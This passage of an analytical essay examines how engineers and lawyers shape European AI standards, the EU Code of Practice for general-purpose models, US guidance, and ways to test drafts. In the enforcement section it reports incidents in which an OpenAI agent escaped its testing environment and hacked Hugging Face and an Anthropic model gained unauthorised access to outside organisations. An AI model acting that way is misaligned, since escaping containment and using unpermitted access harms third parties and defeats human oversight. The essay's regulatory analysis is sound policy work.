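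The same rules that led to these edits also took the legal part out of another definition. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions partly by its purpose of gathering reliable data and checking conformity. It adds that such testing does not count as putting the system on the market if the tester meets certain legal conditions. The draft's definition leaves all this out. The committee explains that it wanted to keep the definition substitutable and that the deleted text referred to specific parts of the Act. A note restores the point about checking conformity. An engineer who reads only the definition would not learn that a trial can count as illegally putting the system on the market if the tester does not meet the conditions.

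Of the first 33 definitions in the draft, 13 come from the Act, 16 come from existing standards, and four have no stated source. Six of the 16 come from a standard on software testing and five from ISO 9000. None of the 16 comes from machine learning. The draft of EN 18286 does define "training" and "machine learning model", using an international vocabulary for AI. Engineers use "validation" for checking a model on data held back during development, but the draft gives the word a meaning from measurement science, with a note that this has little to do with machine learning's validation datasets. The note is a sensible way to prevent a misunderstanding, but the draft still sets aside the engineers' meaning.

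Lawyers' habits had more influence than engineers'. ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which something meets requirements, which engineers would measure on a scale. The draft of EN 18286 drops "degree" and adds "regulatory", so quality becomes a yes-or-no question of whether a system complies with the law.

The definition of "harm" is the best example of a real exchange between engineers and lawyers. Product-safety standards define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The draft of EN 18286 keeps this definition and adds interference with fundamental rights. Because risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a provider must now estimate how likely its software is to violate someone's rights, and how badly. The note on severity lists matters that a human-rights lawyer would raise, such as whether the harm can be undone and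 whether the people affected are children. The draft applies the safety engineers' method to a legal concept, and both sides had to change something to make that possible.

Galison suspected that in an unequal exchange the weaker group supplies the grammar. JTC 21 doesn't fit that pattern well, because the professionals who supplied the grammar also run the procedure. It better fits the linguists' conjecture that a contact language lasts longer when it draws on three or more languages. Neither lawyers nor machine-learning engineers could easily call the vocabulary of these drafts their own.

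### JTC 21 and the six conditions

For each of the six conditions for a trading zone, the table lists the main criticism and the reply that the Commission or the committee has given or could give.

| Condition | Criticism | Defence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable practices on each side | Nobody publishes how many members are lawyers | Companies, officials, academics and campaigners all take part | Probably, but outsiders cannot check |
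| The same object | "Performance" is a measurable result in one definition and an ability in another | Each definition has its own number, so a clause can point to the right one | For harm and risk, yes. For test scores, not yet |
| Shared rules for handling it | The risk draft lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable | No single level would suit every AI system | For writing a text, yes. For judging a result, no |
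| Regular contact | Officials attend but do not write | They come to meetings at every level and catch problems early | Yes, in the working groups |
| A reason to continue | The postponement took away some of the pressure | Companies want the presumption of conformity | Yes, though companies gain the most |
| Both sides contribute | Companies know most about the tests and have most at stake | The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, partly because it understands "risk" differently | For risk, yes. For accuracy, there is no finished text to judge |

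The reason to continue is weaker than it looks. In principle the Commission could press the committee to finish by threatening to write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to write them, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It mentioned guidance as a way to fill the gap in the meantime. Companies that dislike a draft therefore lose little by arguing for another year, while a consumer organisation pays for every extra meeting out of a fixed grant.

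The lack of shared rules for judging a result matters most for evaluation. The scope of prEN 18228 requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify an acceptable level. Under this process approach, two equally careful providers of recruitment software could accept very different rates of wrongful rejection. The draft's detailed clauses on setting the criteria may limit this variation, but its guidance on fundamental rights is in an annex marked "informative", which means that providers do not have to follow it.

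Napolitano makes the same complaint about fairness. She argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies considerable power over its definition. Her examples come from equality law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it delivered job adverts, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both acted after the campaign group Global Witness found a large gap between the sexes in who saw the adverts.

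Napolitano's article appeared on 8 December 2026, while the committee was working on the bias standard, so the criticism could still influence the text. If the final version lets providers choose the measure, a company could pick one that covers its training data but not who sees its adverts, and it would then have the presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The presumption does not extend to equality law, so the company could still lose a discrimination case over the same system.

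## Judging the EU Code of Practice and US guidance for general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots and AI agents. No harmonised standard from JTC 21 exists for these duties, so the EU introduced a Code of Practice, which a provider can sign to show how it meets them. Independent experts wrote the code in a little over nine months, using a very different procedure from a standards committee's.

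### Thirteen writers and a thousand participants

Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 people attended, including people from model companies, businesses that build on their models, academia and civil society groups. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for applying the Act, picked five chairs and eight vice-chairs, spread over four working groups, to write the text instead of the attendees. It chose them partly for their independence, meaning they had no financial interests at stake.

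The chairs collected comments on each draft before publishing the next. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft of November 2024 and 336 on the second draft of that December. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

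Each working group planned to meet three times. At the November meetings, participants could speak, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in polls. The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. By the end, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 responses.

A poll of several hundred people involves far less contact than Galison describes in Room 4-133. If engineers and drafters had that kind of daily contact, it was among the thirteen writers, whose mix of technical and legal backgrounds varied between groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, jointly chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Three other groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which covers evaluations. Their chairs were two AI researchers, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and a former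 member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and mention "challenging legal constraints". Legal input to that chapter probably came mostly from outside these groups, through the AI Office and the comments.

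### "Acceptable risk" from draft to draft

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting outside human control. It does not fix how much of this risk is acceptable, so the Code's drafters had to decide how to handle the word "acceptable".

The third draft of the Code contains no KPIs (key performance indicators), which would have given inspectors figures to check. Its chairs warned readers not to expect any in the final version and sharpened the reporting duties instead.

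The third draft asked signatories to compare their risk analysis with "pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use the comparison to "inform" the decision whether to go ahead with a model. A Lexis+ news item on a draft before the final one describes providers sorting risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers.

The final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a loop. Before release, a provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It also has to write a framework that includes:

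- its acceptance criteria, with tiers of risk and a justification;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to proceed.

The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, which engineers are used to and which few legal documents contain.

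According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and be defined before the assessment. But each provider decides which level of risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company defines two tiers of hacking ability. A lower-tier model can exploit publicly known software flaws, while an upper-tier model can find and exploit new ones without help. The company writes in its framework that it won't release an upper-tier model unless its safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse in a test. Its engineers can run that test, and a lawyer who knows nothing about hacking can check whether the company released a model whose safeguards stopped only seven. Fixing the criteria in advance suits lawyers as well as engineers, since lawyers distrust a party that rewrites its promises. The tier is a good object for trade because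 the two professions don't have to agree on whether nine in ten is safe enough, but it is weak for the same reason.

Nobody has published who proposed which words, so any account of what engineers and lawyers each changed has to rely on where the words were already in use. AI companies had capability thresholds in their own safety policies before the Code existed. "Acceptable" risk is familiar from product-safety law, and the requirement that safeguards be proportionate comes from EU law generally. Companies thus have to justify the engineers' tiers, and the lawyers' word "acceptable" is somewhat less open to interpretation because a company must define it before testing.

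METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for the third draft and another for the final chapter. Comparing them gives a little evidence of how practitioners read the change. The summary of the earlier sample begins with "known unacceptable risks", such as cyber offence and loss of control. The summary in METR (2025) begins with the process of identifying, analysing and accepting risks, and includes timelines to higher tiers. The emphasis moved from a list of dangers to a procedure, though METR may have reorganised the sample for reasons unrelated to the change.

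Elsewhere the two vocabularies mix within a sentence. Under the third draft's principles, measures should be robust against "misspecification", a machine-learning term for a target that fails to capture what its designers wanted, and against "circumvention", a lawyer's concern. The final chapter also has a passage that would help engineers whose company lawyers persuade them to keep the risk register vague. In it, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which an engineer can show to the legal department. But the passage is in the recitals and would not stop an injured person from using the incident report as evidence in court.

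### Signing the Code, or refusing

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the Code's copyright rules overreach. Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

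Signing the Code protects a provider less than following a harmonised standard would. Providers can use the Code to help demonstrate compliance, but adhering to it is not "conclusive evidence" and creates no presumption of conformity. The third draft calls the Code a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If that is right, the AI Office expects even Meta, which refused to sign, to address the topics those chapters cover.

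### Enforcement begins, and finds a gap

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office held informal talks with providers, and the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes such talks as "a first tool of choice". The Office can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, order safeguards, have a model withdrawn and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

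The first formal requests went out on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, from an interview with the commissioner Henna Virkkunen, that the requests covered how providers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

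The harder case concerned two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

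The dispute is about whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both models were still being tested. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had already questioned whether the Act covers such research.

The Code worked around this difference without removing it. Engineers think of a model's life as beginning with training, so the Code asks signatories to manage risk along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. In EU product law, duties typically start when a company places a product on the market. The signatories accepted the engineers' word, and it caused no trouble for a year. But the Code is voluntary and the power to fine comes from the Act, so lawyers now have to settle whether "lifecycle" adds anything that the AI Office can enforce.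 Like the baptised peso note, the word could be exchanged as long as neither side had to act on what it thought the word meant.

The AI Office's safety unit is also short of staff. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding it to 100 people. Soares reports that it had 38 in July 2026.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The duties on systemic risk apply only to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

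Engineers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the prediction takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. This rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

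| Model | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25, above the line |
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^24, just below |

Engineers accept the compute threshold because they can work out a model's training compute before they start, and they have to plan and pay for it anyway. Drafters accept it because it is a rule in Kaplow's sense, one that a company can look up before acting. Engineers treat the threshold as a rough indicator of what a model may be able to do, whereas drafters use it to assign the burden of proof, so a provider whose model exceeds it has to comply or show that the model shouldn't be covered.

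Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability or danger. The smaller model in the table would cross the line if its developer used 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and nobody thinks the difference makes it dangerous. Many models also use only part of their parameters for each token. If the larger model used a quarter of its parameters at a time, its total would fall to 9 × 10^24, below the line, though it might be just as capable. A small model can also learn from a bigger one's answers, and a finished model can do better if it uses more computing when it answers. The final Code asks signatories to consider this extra computing, which a training total leaves out.

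The threshold also covers too many models as computing gets cheaper. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

The Act partly fixes this by treating the number as evidence for its underlying test, which is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not meet that test. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does meet it, and can also change the threshold. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, advises on classifying models, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The chairs urged the Commission to use these tools and to consider thresholds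 that measure capability directly.

Engineers lost the exceptions to the four-fifths rule when they copied the number into software. The AI Act includes its exceptions in the same law as its 10^25 threshold, so the AI Office has no good reason to overlook them. Someone who copies the threshold into a contract or company policy could still leave them out.

The figure is harder to check than to calculate because companies seldom reveal the parameter and token counts of their most advanced models, so the AI Office depends on what they declare. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and evaluation results.

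### American guidance and a voluntary accord

In the United States, the nearest equivalent work happens at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. NIST staff write and publish a draft, invite comments by a deadline, and then revise it. Anyone can comment, but most comments come from companies, universities, trade associations and advocacy groups. In early 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, for comment.

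Unlike a standards committee, NIST doesn't have to bring commenters to consensus, and it doesn't ask companies to sign its guidance, as the EU does with the Code. That makes drafting simpler, but it gives lawyers much less reason to engage, since they have little cause to argue over a margin of error if no duty depends on it. Such guidance would not count as a trading zone, because one profession writes it and nobody has to agree to an exchange. It could still be useful to one, because a measurement laboratory is well placed to write the scoring procedure that a benchmark-based clause needs.

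American companies have also accepted some duties without a shared text on how to test compliance. In a White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised safety controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In December, each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

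In the accord, "standard" also means a rule that a company writes for itself. The auditors are due a month before the standards they would check against, and they would also need to know whose expectations define "unexpected". An engineer could test access against a list of permitted systems, and a drafter could make that list binding, but each company may write its own list. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Auditors could still be the most useful part of the accord, because they would be a third profession, alongside engineers and lawyers, with a reason to demand terms that work at more than one company.

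### Is it too early to standardise?

Both the Code and the accord leave hard questions to the companies. One defence of this is that nobody yet knows enough to answer them in a standard. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, examined this through fairness and bias in large language models and interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. The interviewees valued the international standards bodies for their reputation, careful processes and broad representation. They also saw difficulties with company adoption, who takes part, value judgements and the speed of the technology.

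Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should deal with well-established "trailing-edge" issues and develop partner organisations to handle "leading-edge" technical ones. Ziosi was a vice-chair for the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the argument comes partly from someone who helped build an alternative to the formal route.

Fairness shows why the division into trailing and leading edges is attractive. For recruitment software, a committee can name the groups, count the suitable applicants and compare the rates. A language model may write job adverts, summarise medical files and tell jokes, and these tasks have no common list of right answers or affected people. Waiting for better tests would help only with the measurement. However good the tests become, people will still disagree about which groups a joke may mention, and a specialist partner has no more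 authority to settle that than a standards committee. The division seems sound for cyber tests but less so for fairness, where some of the oldest questions are the least settled.

### The Code on the six conditions

| Condition | The Code of Practice | Compared with JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable practices on each side | Yes among the thirteen, though law was thin on the safety chapter | Easier to check, because the AI Office published the writers' names |
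| The same object | The computing threshold, yes. An "acceptable" risk is the same object only within one company | About equal |
| Shared rules for handling it | A common procedure, with no common level of risk | About equal, since the draft standard on risk has the same gap |
| Regular contact | Probably among the writers. Participants had meetings, polls and surveys | Worse for participants, who could comment but not draft |
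| A reason to continue | A legal deadline, and duties that applied within weeks of the final text | Better |
| Both sides contribute | Yes. Tiers and computing totals from engineers, justification and proportionality from law | Better on evaluation, where JTC 21 has no finished text |

The Code's clearest advantage was speed. It covered its whole subject in less time than EN 18286 took to go from public enquiry to citation. One reason is that its thirteen drafters, who had no financial stake, could settle wording without a vote of national bodies. Outsiders could also read each draft and see what had changed.

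One drawback of this arrangement was that the Code's participants could only send more comments if they disagreed with the text, whereas members of a standards committee can vote against it. The companies had more leverage than other participants because a voluntary code would have had little effect if hardly any of them had signed it. That may be one reason the Code lets each company choose its own level of acceptable risk. But the draft risk standard gives companies the same freedom, which suggests that the difficulty of the subject would have led to this anyway.

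Revising the Code may be harder than writing it. The chairs and vice-chairs asked for a review at regular intervals, such as every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. The AI Office can encourage updates, but under the third draft signatories would have to sign them. A company that dislikes a stricter definition of an acceptable tier could therefore decline the new version and keep to the old one.

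## Checking whether a draft speaks for only one group

A company that declines a revised Code keeps the old wording, so a drafting group should look for faults before anyone signs. The group has the most trouble seeing when the text no longer works for some of its own members. This tends to happen when a score replaces the duty, leaving lawyers nothing to argue about, or when paperwork replaces measurement, leaving engineers nothing to test.

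### When a score stands for the duty

Suppose an early draft required that a provider of recruitment software not wrongly reject suitable applicants, and named a benchmark as one way to show this. A few meetings later, the sentence reads "the provider complies if the software scores at least 90% on the benchmark". The new version is shorter and easier to test, so nobody objects. But a suitable applicant whom the software rejected because of a gap in her career can no longer argue that her rejection broke the clause. Her lawyer can only ask whether the provider ran the test properly, which is a question for engineers.

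Abdu and Jacobs suggest a reason people accept this swap. A technical standard earns trust because experts in the subject agreed on it through a recognised procedure. They argue that people extend this trust to AI evaluations that haven't gone through the procedure, and they call this "the standards metaphor". An evaluation that is seen as a standard seems neutral, designed by experts in whatever it is supposed to measure, and equally suitable for everybody. One of their examples is a safety leaderboard on Hugging Face where visitors can tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Another is the American government's decision in June 2025 to turn its AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations central to its work.

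The borrowed trust also changes who makes the decisions. A company that publishes an evaluation of child safety or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on children or elections. Abdu and Jacobs conclude that decisions move from specialists in consumer protection, civil rights or privacy to AI experts. This could happen in a drafting group without any bad intent, because the engineers have the only numbers.

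A good reply is that measurement and standards have always developed together. People built thermometers long before they agreed on what temperature was, and a committee that insisted on defining it first would have had little evidence to work from. Abdu and Jacobs accept much of this. They say that writing and enforcing standards depends on good evaluations, and that ordinary standards have also served as marketing and given industry an outsized role. Their remaining complaint is mostly that AI evaluations came before any agreed standard.

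The reply seems right about order, but it doesn't address who has the authority to reject an evaluation. Thermometer makers could compare their instruments and discard a bad one. An evaluation that comes first does little damage if the committee can still reject it and people who understand the harm in question help decide. Abdu and Jacobs analyse what companies and governments say about evaluations. They did not follow a committee at work, so their essay explains the temptation better than it shows how often drafting groups give in to it.

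Even a group that keeps its duty in the text may choose a score that measures something else. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a scheme from political science that separates four things:

- the broad idea, with all the meanings people attach to it;
- an explicit definition, which picks some of those meanings and says what to look for;
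- the instrument, such as a set of test questions with scoring rules;
- the measurements that the instrument produces.

Engineers often seem to go straight from a broad idea to a test, and then nobody can say exactly what the score measures. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, gave paid online workers only a general definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have the same problem, because someone must decide whether a match takes 30 tokens or 50 and whether a translation counts. These choices could decide a copyright dispute, though they look like program settings.

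Wallach and colleagues argue from examples and did not count how many evaluations have this fault. Their remedy suits a drafting group because it puts the disputed choices in plain language, so people who can't read code can challenge them. Their main example is a definition of text that demeans social groups. A disabled reader might point out that the definition overlooks calling disabled people "inspirational". Point 2 of the recruitment clause is a similar definition, which says an applicant is suitable if two recruiters independently think so. A trade union can challenge that sentence much more easily than a spreadsheet of labels.

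### When paperwork stands for measurement

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied the opposite failure in American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s barred employers from discriminating but specified little about what they had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices, which became so common that having them looked like obeying the law. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, because these structures signal attention to the law whether or not they change how anyone is treated. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations rule* that judges, too, increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated.

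Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 to study whether deference affected who won. Judges deferred when they treated an employer's policy as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked. In one case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor first and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both facts but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

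By 1999, more than 35% of lower federal court opinions deferred to employers in this way, accepting their policies without scrutiny. Each policy accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was about 70% when a judge examined a policy and found it adequate, so an unexamined policy helped an employer almost as much as one found adequate.

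We can't tell from the opinions whether the policies persuaded the judges or whether the judges cited them to justify a decision they had already made. Krieger and colleagues doubt that the second explanation is enough, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Some structures also worked as promised. Hiring and promotion goals with timetables, which employers had to answer for, increased the number of women and minority managers. *Political Economy and Working Law (2019)*, an essay on Edelman's later book, likewise argues that turning legal duties into management routines is not always harmful. Structures seem to be useful when they commit the employer to a result that an outsider can check.

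AI documentation already shows some of these symptoms. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million descriptions, or "cards", of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Only 1,394 mentioned the AI Act. Of those, 1,129 included a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph about who is responsible, with little on how anyone had complied. One owner wrote that a model fell outside the Act's duties for general-purpose models because its training had used too little computing. The owner cited a figure of 10^23 operations, which comes from a non-binding Commission guideline, not the Act. The low total is only limited evidence of a problem, since many of these projects may have no duties under the Act and companies may handle compliance elsewhere.

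Model cards written by engineers tend to be thorough about the things engineers care about. *AI Transparency Atlas (2025)* reports that, of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, found that cards similarly favoured capabilities and reliability over fairness, explainability and user autonomy. Even a good card can go out of date. In an example from *Governance-as-Code (2026)*, a card still lists a 3% rate of made-up answers after the rate in live use has risen to 9%.

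The American judges gradually came to treat a policy as proof, whereas under the presumption of conformity, European law instructs authorities to draw a similar inference from a cited standard. That inference is reasonable if the standard requires a tested level of performance, but the only standard cited so far, on quality management, sets no such level.

### A merger can be healthy

Engineers and drafters may stop disagreeing because they have come to share both groups' standards, or because one group's way of working has become the only practical one. The first is the good outcome, and it happened in biochemistry, Galison's example of a scientific creole, which kept the standards of proof of both its parent fields. A biochemist who claims that an enzyme drives a reaction has to isolate the enzyme, as a chemist would insist, and show that it matters in a living cell, as a biologist would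 insist. The second happens in the subversive type of trading zone.

A committee that has merged its engineers' and lawyers' standards can look the same from outside as one in which the engineers have absorbed the lawyers. They differ in which objections can still stop a claim. Suppose one member points out that the test questions leaked into the training data, and another points out that a clause puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Either objection can send the draft back in the first committee, but only the leak can in the second.

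A trained profession of AI evaluators and auditors could do for standards what biochemists did for their parent fields. There is demand for such a profession. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers U.S. state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. But the supply of trained people is in doubt. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the state's law requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist".

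That is an opinion column, but research points the same way. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link (2026)* reviews the literature on auditing whole AI systems. More than half of the documents it covers did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. By contrast, outside auditors in American aviation must complete a set course in quality management. The comparison is a little unfair to a young field, since two-thirds of the AI audits in the review were only concepts or proposals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently? (2026)* cites surveys of practising auditors that also found a lack of shared standards, tools and legal protection.

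New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* calls this the first regulated market for AI audits and describes the early evidence as cautionary. It adds that the trouble came from ordering audits without standardising them, as researchers had predicted in 2020.

Several people are trying to build the profession. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)* calls for training in professional norms and bodies that certify individual evaluators. It would also bar evaluators from assessing a company if they or their close family hold shares in it, and bar their employers from selling advice to the companies they assess. The ban on selling advice comes from a 2002 American law on company auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the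 AI auditors, and she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells AI assurance. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes any syllabus hard to keep current.

There are jobs and proposals, but not yet a common training. Rules about shareholdings can make auditors more honest, but auditors would still need to learn two kinds of proof. Recruits from accountancy will probably be good at checking records, and recruits from AI laboratories at checking scores, so a profession that drew on only one of them would repeat the problem it was supposed to solve. A good way to check for this would be to see whether a candidate could fail its entrance exam either for missing a leaked test set or for not noticing who has to prove a breach.

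### Two readers and forty files

A committee can check its own draft without waiting for that profession. The most direct way is to give the same 40 case files to an engineer and a drafter who did not work on the text. Each file contains what an inspector would see, such as a test report, sales material and complaints. The two readers separately decide whether each provider passes the clause. Here are invented results for the recruitment clause.

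| | Drafter passes | Drafter fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer passes** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **Engineer fails** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The readers agree on 26 files out of 40, or 65%. That sounds tolerable until one works out how often they would agree by luck. The engineer passes 75% of the files and the drafter 50%. If they had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would have passed 37.5% of the files (0.75 × 0.5) and both would have failed 12.5% (0.25 × 0.5), so they would have agreed half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

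kappa = (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the Hugging Face study, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that two people classifying 3,332 records agreed 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. The kappa was 0.79 for discussion threads, which are messier. Sorting web pages into six categories is easier than judging legal compliance, so a committee shouldn't expect 0.93, but 0.30 is still poor for a text used to decide who may sell a product.

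The direction of the disagreement is more informative than the kappa. Of the 14 disputed files, the engineer alone passed 12 and the drafter alone passed 2. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would happen about one time in 77. The text probably requires something that engineers think they have supplied and drafters think is missing.

With only 40 files, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.30 runs from about 0 to 0.6. Kappa also depends on which files the committee picks. If 36 files were obvious passes and each reader failed a different two of the remaining four, the readers would agree on 90% of the files but have a kappa slightly below zero. The committee should therefore include plenty of borderline cases.

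A high kappa can also occur because the lawyer has stopped reading as a lawyer. A legal drafter who has spent two years in meetings full of test results may pass any provider whose score is above the threshold, and would then agree perfectly with the engineer. Using outsiders reduces this risk, and so does asking for a written reason with each verdict. If the lawyer's reasons are all about error rates, the kappa doesn't measure agreement between the two professions.

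### If the other group left

Another check is whether each group could use the draft in its own work without the other's help. To test this, the committee can give the draft to an engineer who can't consult a lawyer and ask for a test plan with a budget. It can give the same draft to a lawyer who can't consult an engineer and ask for two short documents, a rejected applicant's complaint and the provider's defence.

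The one-line clause about a macro-F1 of 0.90 would fail for the lawyer because it doesn't name anyone who owes a duty. The clause about an "appropriate" level of accuracy would fail for the engineer. The eight-point clause should do better. The lawyer may need an expert witness to calculate a Wilson interval, but can see from the text what to ask.

This check is more informative than counting each group's terms in the text. Tracing the definition of "performance" in the draft European standard on risk showed where the words came from, but a lawyer may work well with a definition that engineers supplied, and an engineer with one that lawyers supplied.

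This test can still mislead. The lawyer may write a confident complaint based on a misreading that only an engineer would catch. A draft can also pass when each group uses its own half and ignores the other. To check whether the halves are connected, the committee can change a number in the engineers' half and ask the lawyer whether the complaint changes.

### A log of cases that don't fit

The third check takes longer. From the first trial of the draft, somebody keeps a log of cases that the text does not cover, such as an applicant with no fixed address or a system that two companies run together. Each entry records who raised the case, which words failed and what people did instead. The log should continue after publication, when the more unusual cases turn up.

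The Hugging Face study is a small example of why such a list is useful. The coders had set their categories in advance, but then came across owners who claimed that the Act did not apply to them. They added a category for these claims and rechecked everything they had already labelled. Only nine cards went into the new category, but without it the coders would have had to put them in categories that didn't fit.

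The committee should check who raises each entry and whether it leads to a change in the text. If lawyers report most of the misfits but the text changes only when engineers report one, the draft is shifting towards the engineers' views.

An empty log is hard to interpret, because people who never learn that software rejected them can't report it. A full log can also mislead. Of the 15 Hugging Face discussions that alleged a breach of the Act, one user had opened ten, and other users reported three of those as spam. So somebody has to read the entries rather than just count them.

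### Repairing the text, or splitting it

When a check fails, the group should read the disputed files before rewriting the whole clause, and use Wallach and colleagues' distinction to work out whether the argument is over a concept or an instrument.

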